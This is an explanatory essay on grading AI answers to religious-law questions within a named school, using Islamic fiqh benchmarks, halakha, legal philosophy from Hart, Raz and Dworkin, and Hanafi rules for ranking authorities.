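# Grading AI answers as correct within a named religious or legal school

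## What it means to grade an answer within a school

Grading within a school is a way of scoring AI answers to questions of religious law. Testers name a tradition, such as the Hanafi school of Islamic law or halakha (Jewish religious law), and experts trained in that tradition judge whether an answer is right by its standards, not whether the tradition itself is right. The method is needed because millions of Muslims now turn to chatbots for religious guidance (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, *IslamicLegalBench*, 2026), and many of the questions they might ask have no answer that every tradition accepts.

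### One question, four answers

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the four main schools of Sunni Islamic law, using a dataset called FiqhQA. One of its questions is whether a funeral prayer for an absent person is prescribed. Muslims normally hold this prayer with the body in front of them, and the question is whether people in one place may hold it for somebody who died in another. The dataset gives an answer for each school, which is no for the Hanafi and Maliki schools and yes for the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools.

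All four schools argue from the same event. When the Negus of Abyssinia died, Muhammad announced the death the same day, lined people up in rows and led the funeral prayer for him from afar. Hanafi and Maliki jurists regard this as a privilege unique to the Prophet. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists reply that two authentic reports establish the practice, and that anyone who claims a privilege has to show evidence for it. *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 484*, from Malaysia's Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, quotes the Maliki scholar Ibn Battal, who observed that the Prophet never prayed this way for the many companions who died in other lands. Azam's *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?* gives a Hanafi explanation from Ibn al-Humam, that the bier rose into the Prophet's presence and so the dead man was not absent. The Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi, whom Islam Q&A quotes,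 thought his opponents had no valid answer to the report about the Negus.

Even a grader who knows every step of this dispute can't mark the bare answer "No, it is not prescribed" until she knows which school the question was about. The answer is correct in Hanafi law but wrong in Shafi'i law. Similarly, nobody can answer "Is it legal to drive on the left?" without knowing which country the driver is in.

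*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, includes both kinds of question. In 820 items, the question names a school and only one option is right. One item asks for the Shafi'i position on performing the five daily prayers in congregation. The right option is "communal obligation", a duty that lapses for everyone else once enough people perform it. The wrong options include the Maliki position (recommended) and the Hanbali one (an individual obligation). Another 800 items ask for the ruling on a topic without naming a school. All four options are right, one for each school, so an option that counts as an error in the first set could be correct here. The test leaves these items out of the accuracy score and uses them only to show which school's rulings a model tends to choose.

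Mathabah's *Funeral Prayer in Absentia* supports FiqhQA's four verdicts on the absent funeral, with the same division of two schools against two. But Azam writes that the prayer is permitted in the Hanbali school and recommended in the Shafi'i school, while Mathabah says both schools permit it. Islamic law distinguishes permitted acts from recommended ones, so even with the school named, a grader may have to ask whether "yes" means the prayer is permitted or recommended.

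### Why a reward needs a standard

Much of the interest in checkable answers comes from their use in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form of reward for tasks with an exact check, which is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is then to maximize the average reward over a large set of questions and reference answers.

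Some subjects have undisputed reference answers or equivalent tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, which software can check symbolically or by verifying a proof; code, which must pass its tests; formal logic; games with a winner; and factual questions whose answers a program can look up in a database. Training against such checks has worked well on mathematics and code, but *RLPR* (2025) describes it as restricted to fields with robust verifiers.

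If a developer trains a model on the funeral question with the Hanafi reference answer, the model gets a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes", and it learns Hanafi law as though it were the law. With the Shafi'i reference, it learns the opposite. If half the copies of the question carry one reference and half the other, both answers get an average reward of one half, so training favors neither. This happens because religious law has several reference answers for one question and the question alone does not determine which to use, whereas a sum in mathematics has the same answer whoever checks it.

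Once the school is named, a question such as the one about the absent funeral prayer has a single reference answer, in this case the Hanafi one. This makes it similar to the factual entry on the *Hitchhiker's Guide* list, where checking means looking something up. But rulings are written as sentences, and two sentences can state the same law in different words, or state nearly the same law. A person or program has to decide whether they match.

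### References, graders and judges

A reference answer is the answer that a test's makers fix in advance and compare with the model's. Atif and colleagues took theirs from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the schools' positions topic by topic. For IslamicLegalBench, a law professor read 38 books of Islamic law and extracted 271 questions with their answers. A reference answer usually includes more than a verdict. FiqhQA's Hanafi reference on the absent funeral states that the prayer is not prescribed and gives the Prophet's privilege as the reason. If a model gave the same verdict but supported it with Ibn al-Humam's story of the bier, it would be citing a respected Hanafi authority but departing from part of the reference. The test's makers have to decide, preferably before grading starts, whether the model should lose marks for this.

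An insider grader, meaning an expert trained in the school, has knowledge that the reference leaves out, such as what the school means by its terms. Atif and colleagues give the example of *wajib* (obligatory), which has its own meaning in Hanafi law but is equivalent to *fard* in the other schools. Someone who had studied only Shafi'i law might pass a Hanafi answer that confused the two. Experts can also catch faults in the test itself. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University reviewed 213 of the law questions in IslamicMMLU, approving 207 and rejecting three, two of them because they credited a ruling to the wrong school.

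A model judge is a language model that compares answers with the reference in place of a person. In the FiqhQA study, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the reference and the model's answer, marked the answer correct or incorrect, and rated the match from 1 (the two contradict each other) to 3 (they mean the same). Elmahjub and colleagues told their judge to look for the core elements of the reference and to allow any phrasing. In principle, such a judge can tell whether two texts agree without knowing Hanafi law, so researchers can run it over thousands of answers. But because it relies on the reference, a mistake there carries into the grade, and a sound point that the reference omits may earn nothing. Atif and colleagues concede that relevant extra information could even lower an answer's rating from 3 to 2.

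### The Sunni schools

The Federal Judicial Center's *Islamic Law*, an introduction for American judges, explains that Islamic law rests on two bodies of text, the Quran and the Sunna. The Sunna is the sayings and conduct of Muhammad, which survive in reports called hadith. Where these texts do not settle a question, jurists extend a known rule to new facts by analogy (*qiyas*) or rely on the consensus of scholars (*ijma*).

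After Muhammad's death, his companions settled in different cities and answered questions there, and their students carried on their ways of reading the texts (Hamdeh 2020, *What is a Madhhab?*). Four of the Sunni schools that grew out of this teaching survive, each named after its founder. A school (in Arabic, *madhhab*) is a shared method of interpretation, and Hamdeh warns against equating it with the founder's opinions. Scholars who follow the method may contradict the founder. In the Hanafi school, for example, the dominant view is often that of Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani rather than Abu Hanifa. A school therefore includes opinions that are not its endorsed position, and the one with the most legal weight is usually the relied-upon opinion (*mu'tamad*).

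| School | Method, after the Federal Judicial Center | Authoritative books, after Elmahjub and colleagues | Absent funeral prayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Favours reason and analogy; strict about which hadith count; allows equity to soften a text | al-Quduri's *Mukhtasar*; al-Sarakhsi's *al-Mabsut* | Not prescribed |
| Maliki | Relies on the traditions of early Medina; weighs public benefit | Malik's *al-Muwatta'*; Khalil's *Mukhtasar* | Not prescribed |
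| Shafi'i | Keeps to the texts; accepts more hadith; limits analogy and rejects equity | al-Shafi'i's *al-Umm*; al-Mawardi's *al-Hawi al-Kabir* | Prescribed |
| Hanbali | Reads the Quran most literally; limits analogy | Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*; al-Mardawi's *al-Insaf* | Prescribed |

One can sometimes see a connection between a school's methods and its verdicts, though the methods do not mechanically produce the verdicts. Ibn Battal's argument that later Muslims never repeated the prayer is what one might expect from a school that gives such weight to the practice of the early community. Shi'i Muslims have their own schools, and Elmahjub and colleagues include two of them, the Twelver and the Zaydi, as well as the small Zahiri school.

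### Halakha

Jewish law has no equivalent of the four schools. It has branches, such as the Ashkenazi and the Sephardi, and individual authorities whose decisions carry weight. Its literature comes in three main kinds. The Talmud records the legal debates of the early rabbis, often without resolving them. Codes, of which the sixteenth-century *Shulchan Arukh* is the best known, arrange the conclusions by subject. Responsa are rabbis' written replies to particular questions.

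A grader who had only the codes would miss the reasoning behind the rulings, which people inside the tradition care about. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shiur 6a Halakha and Gemara*, a lesson on the purpose of Talmud study, presents halakha as a system of learning and not just a fixed set of rulings, so the student has to follow the argument that led to each conclusion. The Talmud also distinguishes a statement of the law from permission to act on it. In *Bava Batra 130b*, in Sefaria's edition, Rabbi Asi asks his teacher Rabbi Yohanan whether the students should act when he tells them "this is the halakha". Rabbi Yohanan tells him they should wait until he calls it practical halakha.

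### Three things a grader might be asked

Both traditions, then, have words for the law in general and for the law as someone applies it. A ruling is a school's position on a type of act. A fatwa is a qualified Muslim jurist's opinion in answer to a particular question, and a psak is a rabbi's decision in answer to one. FiqhQA covers only rulings, and Atif and colleagues say they left out fatwas because these are more specific and depend on context. The reasoning that extends the law to facts its books do not mention falls between the general position and the individual decision. So "Is this answer correct by Hanafi standards?" can mean three different things.

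Grading an answer within a school can mean checking whether it matches what the school's books say. The grader then has to find the passage. Most existing test items are of this sort or simpler. Of the 718 items in IslamicLegalBench, 509 test basic recall, including who wrote a given book. A harder item requires listing the conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract (a sale with payment now and delivery later), as given on a cited page.

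Grading an answer within a school can also mean asking whether the school's method implies it. Hamdeh's example is marijuana, which the Quran does not mention. A jurist identifies the effective cause (*'illa*) of the ban on intoxicants, the impairment of reason, and extends the ban to marijuana. IslamicLegalBench has 12 items that apply a rule to new facts, including one about selling a car that the seller intends to buy next week. To grade such answers, the grader has to know the limits the tradition places on analogy. The same page of the Talmud treats comparing cases as the normal way to extend the law, then records Rav Ashi's exception for animals with fatal wounds. A cut on one side of an organ may kill the animal while a cut on the other side does not, so nobody may reason from one wound to another.

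The remaining possibility is to grade whether the answer tells the person asking what they should do. *Qu'est-ce que La Fatwa?*, from Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Iftaa, divides the work of answering into four stages. The mufti (the jurist who gives the fatwa) establishes the questioner's situation, assigns it to a category of law, derives the ruling, and applies that ruling to the situation, taking account of time, place, people and conditions. A change in any of these can change the fatwa. Jewish commentators saw the same problem for a student who watches his teacher decide a case. According to the Steinsaltz Center's (2017) summary of the medieval commentator Rashbam, the student cannot know all the facts that may have been special to the case, and the decision may have been a one-time ruling.

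A school's general rule may not settle a particular case, as a Malaysian ruling on the funeral prayer shows. During the country's COVID lockdown, someone asked the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office whether he could perform the prayer in absentia for Muslims who had died. The Office follows the Shafi'i school on this point, and it quoted al-Nawawi's ruling that the prayer is permissible when the deceased is in another town. *Funeral Prayer in Absentia*, by Rasheed, states the Shafi'i condition that whoever prays must be away from the town of the deceased, so al-Nawawi's ruling did not settle the matter for someone confined at home in the town where the death occurred. The Office turned to a later Shafi'i jurist, al-Malibari, who allowed the prayer for those unable to attend because of confinement or illness, and reasoned that people under lockdown could rely on this. It added that they could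 instead pray at the grave once the lockdown order ended.

Suppose a model had told the same questioner, "No, not for a death in your own town." The answer accurately reports the condition that Rasheed states, but it is wrong as advice to this man under the Office's reading of Shafi'i law. A judge using FiqhQA's Shafi'i reference might well mark it wrong for a different reason, because that reference gives the prayer as prescribed and includes the argument from the two reports, but has no condition about the town.

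## Whether naming a school turns a normative question into a factual one

The case for grading within a school rests on a short argument. With the funeral prayer for an absent person as the example, it runs as follows:

1. "Is this prayer permitted?" is a normative question, because it asks what people may do.
2. "Is this prayer permitted in Hanafi law?" is a question about a body of law.
3. Someone who does not accept Hanafi law can answer it correctly.
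4. If someone can answer a question correctly without accepting the norms it is about, the question is factual.
5. So "Is this prayer permitted in Hanafi law?" is a factual question.

If the argument works, graders can mark an answer without first deciding whether the Hanafi school is right about God's law, and when two graders disagree, at least one has made a mistake about the school. Most of the argument is sound, but its weak point is the inference that if an outsider can answer a question, the question is factual. This weakness matters much more for some questions than for others.

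### Answering without accepting

*Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes a case from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz that fits chatbots well. An Orthodox Jew who does not know Jewish law well asks advice of a Catholic friend who is an expert in it. "What should I do?" he asks, and both men understand that he means according to his religion. The friend tells him, and neither thinks the friend is giving his own view of what the man really ought to do.

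This supports the premise that an outsider can answer. It also complicates the contrast between the two questions, because a question that names no school can still be about a particular body of law. The man never says "in Jewish law" because his friend knows who is asking. A chatbot often has no information about who is asking, which is one reason for test-makers to name the school in the question.

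Most of the later debate starts from H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). The chapter "The Foundations of a Legal System" contrasts two kinds of statement about law. A person who says "It is the law that ..." usually makes an internal statement, because he accepts his community's test for what counts as law and applies it. A person who says that in England they recognize as law whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts makes an external statement, because he is reporting, as an outsider, that other people accept a test. Hart calls such a test a rule of recognition. It typically lists several sources of law and ranks them, as English law ranks statutes above custom and precedent.

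External statements are the best support for the argument. "Hanafi jurists hold that the prayer is not prescribed" is a claim about jurists, and a Hanafi, a Shafi'i and an atheist could all check it in the same books.

The Catholic friend, however, seems to make neither kind of statement. He tells the man what to do, rather than only reporting what Orthodox Jews accept, but he does not accept the rules himself. Raz calls this a detached statement, meaning a normative statement made from a point of view that the speaker adopts without sharing. Carpentier, in *Legal Statements* (2023), discusses another of Raz's examples, in which a meat-eater at dinner tells a vegetarian that he ought not to eat a dish because it has meat in it. Lawyers talk this way all the time, since a lawyer can advise a client on what he must do without believing that anyone ought to obey the law. Hart had noticed something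 similar in teachers of Roman law, who argue about the validity of its rules and solve problems under them as if the system were still in force. When a chatbot tells a Hanafi user not to hold the funeral prayer, it is natural to read the answer as a detached statement too.

R. M. Hare's idea of an "ought" in inverted commas, from *The Language of Morals* (1952), suggests a simpler reading, in which the speaker only mentions the word "ought", as when quoting somebody. Carpentier reports that Martin Golding proposed this reading as a way to understand Hans Kelsen, the legal theorist who held that legal scholars use "ought" descriptively. "According to this law, one ought to fast" would then mean only that the law has the same meaning as the words "one ought to fast". Hart put this reading to Kelsen when he visited him at Berkeley, but Kelsen rejected it, insisting that legal scholars describe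 what the words of the law mean and do not just mention them.

Hart then tried a comparison with translation. A German officer in a prison camp orders the prisoners to stand, and an interpreter calls out "Stand up!" in English. The interpreter uses the words without giving an order of his own. Carpentier agrees with Eugenio Bulygin's objection that a translator's job is not to describe the original. If "stand up" here only meant that the officer had said "stand up", the interpreter would again be quoting the words rather than using them.

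The inverted-commas reading would suit a test-maker because checking a quotation is a plainly factual task. It works when a book contains a sentence that answers the question, but al-Nawawi's ruling did not cover the case of the Malaysian under lockdown. An outsider who answered him would have to apply Shafi'i law, not only quote it.

### What the outsider's "ought" means

McBride tries to say exactly what the Catholic friend has asserted. The obvious candidate is a conditional:

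*If you intend to follow Orthodox Jewish law, you ought to do this.*

McBride rejects it. The man does intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, so it would follow that he really ought to do the thing, and McBride denies that anyone can get an "ought" out of a mere intention. He therefore moves the "ought" to the front, so that it governs the whole conditional:

*You ought: if you intend to follow Orthodox Jewish law, to do this.*

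The man can now comply either by doing what rabbinic law requires or by ceasing to intend to follow it. McBride shows why this matters with the example "you ought, if you intend to be a serial killer, to murder several people." Worded this way, the requirement is harmless, because you can meet it by giving up the intention, and the norm against murder requires you to meet it that way.

If this is right, a grader who marks an answer correct in Hanafi law has not said that the user ought to act on it. She may even think the ruling is bad. Raz allows for the same combination in state law. A person who calls a law valid but immoral makes a detached statement about the law and a committed one about morality.

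Philosophers disagree about whether Hart's theory can account for the Catholic friend. On Hart's analysis, an internal legal statement partly expresses the speaker's acceptance of a set of norms, and the friend accepts none of them. Raz raised this as an objection to Hart. He also argued that no purely descriptive account of a normative practice can be satisfactory. Kevin Toh's *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007) defends Hart on both points, arguing that his theory, or a similar one, can answer Raz. *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* criticizes Raz on different grounds, using Hare's test, under which an "ought" is moral only if the judgment has to come with the speaker's own endorsement. The friend's "ought" fails that test, which is awkward for Raz because he thinks the word has the same meaning in law and in morality.

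The dispute over whether to call the Catholic friend's answer a statement of fact matters less for grading than one might expect. If Toh is right, a tester can say everything she needs to about Hanafi practice in external statements, while if Raz is right, some of her statements will be normative in form, though she is not committed to them. In both cases the friend's answer can be right or wrong, and another expert can tell which.

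### Outsiders can still have to evaluate

Ronald Dworkin raised a more serious objection in *Law's Empire* (1986), where he attacked what he called the "plain fact" view of law. On this view, the law is whatever legal institutions have decided in the past, so one can always answer a legal question by looking in the right books. A test-maker hopes that something very close to this is true of Hanafi law.

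Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *The Grounds of Law*, sets out the objection with one of Dworkin's examples, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour in California. Two people may disagree about the limit because they disagree about whether the statute book contains it, which Dworkin calls an empirical disagreement. But they may also agree about every word in the statute book and still disagree about what the law is, because they disagree about how those words bear on it. Dworkin calls this theoretical disagreement, and judges often disagree in this way. He compares them to critics who agree on which words make up Yeats's "Sailing to Byzantium" but disagree about what the poem means. Duarte d'Almeida adds that if a critic calls it a lament about growing old, facts about Yeats's age or intentions could not establish this by themselves. The critic also needs a view about how one ought to read the poem.

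The poem example shows what is wrong with the argument's fourth premise. A critic can interpret Yeats without sharing any of his beliefs, but it does not follow that her interpretation is a plain matter of fact, because she still has to judge which reading is better. Similarly, an outsider working in Hanafi law need not accept the law, but when the authorities' words allow two readings she has to choose one, and the choice may depend on which reading makes better sense of the law's purposes.

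One might reply that Dworkin was attacking a view nobody held, and Duarte d'Almeida thinks this is true at least of Hart. Law depends on historical facts in the sense that there would be no law unless legislators and judges did certain things. Poetry depends on historical facts in the same sense, because it exists only if people write and read poems. It doesn't follow that questions inside either practice have purely factual answers. This seems right, and it clears Hart, but it doesn't rescue the argument from relativizing, which depends on the mistaken inference Duarte d'Almeida describes. The existence of a Hanafi school, with its particular jurists and books, is a historical fact, but this doesn't show that every question of Hanafi law has a factual answer.

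A better reply is to relativize again. If the grader has to decide which of two readings is better, she can ask which is better by Hanafi standards. She then relies on the school's own rules for weighing texts and authorities, not on her personal views. This reply works in many cases, because jurists wrote a great deal about those rules, but it probably does not work in all. Hart himself accepts that questions about the exact content and scope of a rule of recognition sometimes have no clear answer. In such cases, two loyal Hanafis could apply the same standards and reach different results without either of them misreporting anything. McBride similarly holds that finding out what rabbinic law requires may call for moral judgment but need not, and that descriptive facts play a key part in either case.

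Defining "correct in Hanafi law" as "what a panel of Hanafi experts would pass" creates a factual question that can be settled by convening the panel, but it misdescribes how the experts grade. Hart made a similar objection to theorists who held that calling a rule valid means predicting that courts will enforce it. He points out that a judge who calls a rule valid is giving part of his reason for the decision, not forecasting his own behavior. Likewise, a grader passes an answer because she thinks it is good Hanafi law. If "good Hanafi law" just meant "what the graders will pass", she could only guess what her colleagues would do, and the panel could never be wrong.

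The fourth premise should therefore be weaker. If someone can answer a question without accepting the norms it is about, graders can mark the answer without deciding whether those norms are right. The answer is a matter of fact only to the extent that the school's shared standards determine it.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The question is most clearly factual when a grader asks whether an answer matches what the school's books contain. Duarte d'Almeida raises a small complication with an example about California. Anyone can check whether a certain volume contains a sentence about 55 miles an hour, but the sentence matters only if that volume is the official statute book, which depends on further law about who may legislate and how. Similarly, it is easy to check that Khalil's *Mukhtasar* contains a sentence, but this doesn't establish the book's standing among Maliki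 jurists. Where the jurists agree about a book's standing, however, an outsider can report their agreement as a fact, and the argument from relativizing holds.

Naming a school does less to make the question factual when the grader asks what the school's method implies. Elmahjub and colleagues observe that schools reach different valid rulings by applying different methods to the same source texts. They conclude that evaluators have to assess whether the reasoning is coherent within a school's method, not only compare the answer with a single correct one. Coherence comes in degrees, and two experts may weigh the same gap in an argument differently. This does not make the grade arbitrary. A model that reasoned from one fatal wound in an animal to another would break an explicit Talmudic limit on analogy, and every competent grader should catch it. But somewhere between such an error and a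 perfect argument, the grade becomes an expert's judgment of quality.

If the grader asks whether the answer tells this person what he should do, the argument fails as stated. The question may leave out relevant facts. Even if it includes them all, the grader has to weigh conflicting considerations, and it is not obvious that the school's standards settle how much each should count for this man in his situation. Who gives the answer can also matter. Hart compares the rule of recognition to the scoring rule of a game. Players and umpire both apply the scoring rule, but other rules give the umpire's declarations a special status. A spectator who shouts "Out!" may be right, but the batsman stays in until the umpire agrees. Some religious decisions work like the umpire's. Their content can be right or wrong, but they also count as decisions because of who gave them, and grading an answer as accurate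 cannot give it that status.

### Information and psak

In *AI for Halacha*, a column of August 2026, Rabbi Daniel Mann separates halakhic information from psak, a ruling by a halakhic decisor. He describes the column as in line with the broad consensus among rabbis in his communities. A question calls only for information when the law is clearly established and the person asking doesn't know it or has forgotten it. People have always taken such questions to a better-informed acquaintance rather than a decisor, and Mann expects that they will one day trust AI with them. A new question, or a dilemma with conflicting factors or personal sensitivities, needs a psak.

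On this account, a question needs a psak when established law does not settle it, whether or not the question is about a particular person. Someone who asks which blessing to say over the apple in his hand is asking about his own case, but the law is settled and he only needs information. So the argument from relativizing can hold for some personal questions too.

Mann allows that machines might someday surpass people in memory, analysis and application of halakha, though later than in most other fields. He bases his view instead on Deuteronomy 17, where the procedure for deciding hard matters involves human scholars, and on the Talmud, where their decision outweighs even a divine omen. He also sees some value in the help that heaven gives a God-fearing person who toils over an answer. In *AI and Psak*, a Crown Heights podcast episode, Rabbi Yosef Braun is asked whether perfect accuracy would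 change the status of asking an AI. On Mann's reasoning, accuracy could not be enough, because a divine omen is presumably accurate and the scholars' decision still outweighs it.

A fatwa is a qualified jurist's opinion. Someone who believes that only a qualified human can issue one can likewise accept that a chatbot's answer matches what a mufti would have told the questioner, and still deny that it is a fatwa. Dar al-Iftaa lists four stages in producing a fatwa, and a grader who has a reference ruling mostly checks the result of one, the derivation of the ruling.

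In *Saving Torah Lishma*, Moshe Koppel describes a tool that his AI lab, Dicta, built to answer halakhic questions from a digital library. It worked better than he had expected, but rabbis wanted sources and resented having a tool decide the question, while ordinary users jumped to the answer and skipped the study. Under his rule for the new version, the tool gives a conclusion only if the user asks for one, and only after it has laid out the range of opinion. His reason, which is close to Mann's, is that a machine can describe what each position implies in general, but adapting the sources to a situation, with its human subtleties, is work for a person.

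General chatbots sometimes also decline to rule on a person's own questions but answer questions about the law. Brand, in *The Robot Rabbi*, asked ChatGPT-5 in 2025 to be his rabbi and rule on his questions. It declined, even after he promised to supply all the relevant information and answer follow-up questions. It offered instead to collect sources, set out the main opinions and draft a page for him to take to a human rabbi. In a separate conversation, Brand gave it a question from an Israeli rabbinate exam about how authorities reconcile two rules. The Tur, a medieval code, forbids using a vessel without holes after someone has salted meat in it, but an accepted rule holds that salting does not affect vessels. The model answered without reservations, in rabbinic Hebrew, and distinguished dry salting from cases where blood and liquid collect in the vessel. Brand did not check its sources,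 so the example is not evidence that the answer was right.

Test-makers can't ignore the distinction, because it is part of the standards they claim to apply. Suppose two answers have the same content, but one begins "Most authorities permit this" and the other "I rule that you may do this". A grader who shares Mann's view might pass the first and object to the second because the model had no standing to issue a ruling. The grading instructions should specify whether that counts as an error.

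### Factual is not the same as cheap to check

A question that is factual in every sense discussed so far may still take a lot of work to grade. Mann complains of two faults in current models that illustrate this. Sometimes a model cites a source that does not exist, which anyone with a good library can discover in a few minutes. At other times it interprets one source correctly and bases its answer on it, but misses that most opinions disagree. This is also a factual error, and to catch it the checker has to know the other opinions, and may have to read a good deal to be sure of the majority.

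Mann also asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods that have one correct answer, but their answers and accuracy varied on the foods where authorities disagree. A test with seven foods and one examiner is weak evidence, and Mann does not give the individual answers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if models do well on questions where every book agrees. Those questions are also the easiest for a grader to check, so a test made up of them might overstate how accurate the models are.

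Koppel's other rules affect how much work it takes to check an answer. One requires the tool to ground every claim in an authoritative source that the user can retrieve, which rules out invented citations. Another is meant to prevent one-sided answers by requiring the tool to present the full range of opinion within the user's chosen library. But a user who wants to verify that the range is full has the same problem as Mann's checker, because nothing in the answer shows that an opinion is missing.

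The results of Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that graders may also miss more faults in answers that are hard to check. On tasks that need exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions of a contract, they found rates of fabricated or unfounded content as high as 73 percent. Models did better on tasks classed as more complex, such as finding the rationale of a rule. The researchers attribute this to general, wordy reasoning that looks competent without precise knowledge of the texts. If they are right, scores on complex tasks are higher partly because fluent arguments are hard to fault. But the models may also be better at explaining rules than at reciting them, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

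A question can also call for judgment and still be easy to check. The Malaysian mufti's office had to use judgment to decide that people under lockdown could rely on al-Malibari. Now that the office has published its decision, a clerk could check whether a model's answer agrees with it. Many reference answers probably work like this. Someone with authority or expertise exercises judgment once, and the grader compares every later answer with the result. This is a sensible way to get a reward for training, but it measures agreement with the authority consulted. Whether that agreement amounts to correctness in the school depends on how far the school's other authorities would have decided the same way.

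### Choosing the school

Even where the argument holds, it gives a developer no basis for choosing which school to name. Hart's discussion of ultimate rules explains why. One can show that a by-law is valid by pointing to the order that authorized it, then to the statute behind the order, and then to the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart thinks questions about validity stop there, because asking whether that last rule is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. One can still ask whether it is a good rule to have, or whether anyone has a moral obligation to support a system based on it, but those are questions of value that the system's own tests do not answer.

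In McBride's terms, naming a school completes the clause "if you intend to follow ..." but leaves open whether to have that intention. A Hanafi may have excellent reasons for following his school, and the school may even have rules about who should follow it. But telling someone who is undecided between the Hanafi and Shafi'i schools that Hanafi law supports following the Hanafi school doesn't help them choose. Whether a tradition regards several schools' opinions as true at once is a separate question.

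Someone has to choose a school whenever a model answers a real person. Koppel's design lets the user choose a library, such as Chabad, Sephardi or Ashkenazi, and see the range of opinion inside it. If the user of a general chatbot names no school, the chatbot has to ask or use a default, which its developers may have set unintentionally through the data they used. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that collections of fatwas from a single source could create a "legal monoculture" that erases the diversity of Islamic law. Grading within a school would not necessarily reveal this problem. If the default is Hanafi, a Hanafi grader can correctly certify that the answers are good Hanafi law, even though the chatbot has told a Shafi'i user that he is not allowed to hold a prayer his own school prescribes.

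## Naming the school precisely enough to settle its internal disputes

Even a user who is certainly Hanafi can get two conflicting answers from Hanafi law. Suppose a man leaves an estate of 90,000, and his only possible heirs are his paternal grandfather and one full brother. Abu Hanifa held that the grandfather takes everything. His two leading students, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, held that the two share it as brothers would, getting 45,000 each. All three are founding authorities of the school, so if a test asks how much the brother inherits in Hanafi law, a grader can find support for both 0 and 45,000.

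Neither side made a mistake. The problem did not arise in the Prophet's lifetime, no verse of the Quran deals with it directly, and his companions already disagreed about it. *Analisis Pendapat Imam Abu Hanifah tentang Kewarisan Kakek bersama Saudara* explains that Abu Hanifa argued by analogy. When a man has no living son, his son's son takes the son's place and excludes the brothers, so it is reasonable for the father's father to take a missing father's place in the same way. Abu Hanifa's students let the grandfather take the larger of an equal share with the brothers or a third of the estate. With one brother, an equal share is 45,000 and a third is 30,000, so he takes the equal share. With three brothers, an equal share would be only 22,500, so he would take the third and leave them 20,000 each.

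Hanafi jurists have written down many of their rules for resolving disputes between authorities, and a grader can use these rules to choose between the two answers. Whether "Hanafi" is a precise enough label for this question depends on whether the rules select one answer.

Existing tests mostly don't address this problem. FiqhQA's Hanafi reference on the absent funeral, for example, gives only Abu Hanifa's view. In some experiments, Atif and colleagues do instruct models to mention any disagreement within the school. They also admit that representing even one school accurately is complex. They knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several Hanafi entries where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions, so similar faults may well remain in the entries for the other three schools.

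### How Hanafis choose among their authorities

In 1827 the Damascus jurist Ibn Abidin wrote a commentary on his own teaching poem about the work of a mufti. According to *On reading two epistles of Muhammad Amin Ibn ‘Abidin of Damascus*, he ranks the school's books first and then its jurists. ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn (2020), in *The Principles of Iftā and its Etiquettes*, combine this commentary with a manual by the contemporary jurist Taqi Uthmani, and the English edition reduces the rules to a flowchart. A mufti who is not qualified to weigh the evidence for himself proceeds roughly as follows:

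1. If the founding authorities left only one view, he follows it.
2. If they left several, he looks for a preference (*tarjih*) expressed by later jurists who were qualified to weigh the evidence. If they preferred one view, he follows that view, whoever first held it.
3. If later jurists preferred different views, he compares their preferences, using a list of tie-breakers.
4. If nobody expressed a preference, he takes the view in the *zahir al-riwaya*, six books by al-Shaybani that transmit the founders' positions most reliably. If these books differ, the latest normally prevails.
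5. If the views appear only in less well-attested works, he takes Abu Hanifa's, then Abu Yusuf's, then al-Shaybani's, and after that the view of Zufar or al-Hasan ibn Ziyad, two other students.
6. If the founders left no view at all, he follows the later jurists, or most of them if they disagree.

Abu Hanifa's opinion is the general default, but Khan, in *Leaving the Position of Abu Hanifa*, gives three reasons for departing from it: stronger evidence, pressing need and a change in custom. Later jurists' preferences are supposed to take account of these already, so an ordinary mufti looks for a preference before falling back on Abu Hanifa's opinion. These jurists sometimes preferred even Zufar's opinion to those of the three senior authorities. *On reading two epistles* counts seventeen such cases, while ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn count twenty.

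A marriage case shows how much the order matters. In the school's authoritative manuals, a woman's marriage to an unsuitable man without her guardian is valid, though the guardian may annul it. But al-Hasan ibn Ziyad reported that Abu Hanifa held that no marriage takes place. The manuals omit this report, but later jurists explicitly preferred it, so it became the relied-upon opinion. If a test's makers copied their reference answer from one of the manuals, a judge comparing answers with that text would mark the relied-upon opinion wrong.

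Preferences can also be implicit. The jurist Qadi Khan announced that he would put the preferred view first. Works that argue for their conclusions, such as al-Marghinani's *al-Hidaya*, usually present the evidence for the preferred view last. Al-Nasafi gave the rule that when a book lists three views, the preferred one is the first or the last. Including a view in an authoritative manual also counts as an implicit preference for it. An explicit preference overrides an implicit one, and this rule decided the marriage case.

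Hanafis rank kinds of book as well as people. Other things being equal, the short manuals come before the commentaries on them, and the commentaries come before collections of fatwas. Suppose an imam realizes that he led the prayer without having washed for it. The preferred view in two commentaries is that he must try to tell the people he knows were praying behind him. In three other works, the preferred view is that he need not. Al-Haskafi chose the first view because commentaries outrank fatwas. Naming a jurist would not have settled the matter, since al-Zahidi wrote works on both sides.

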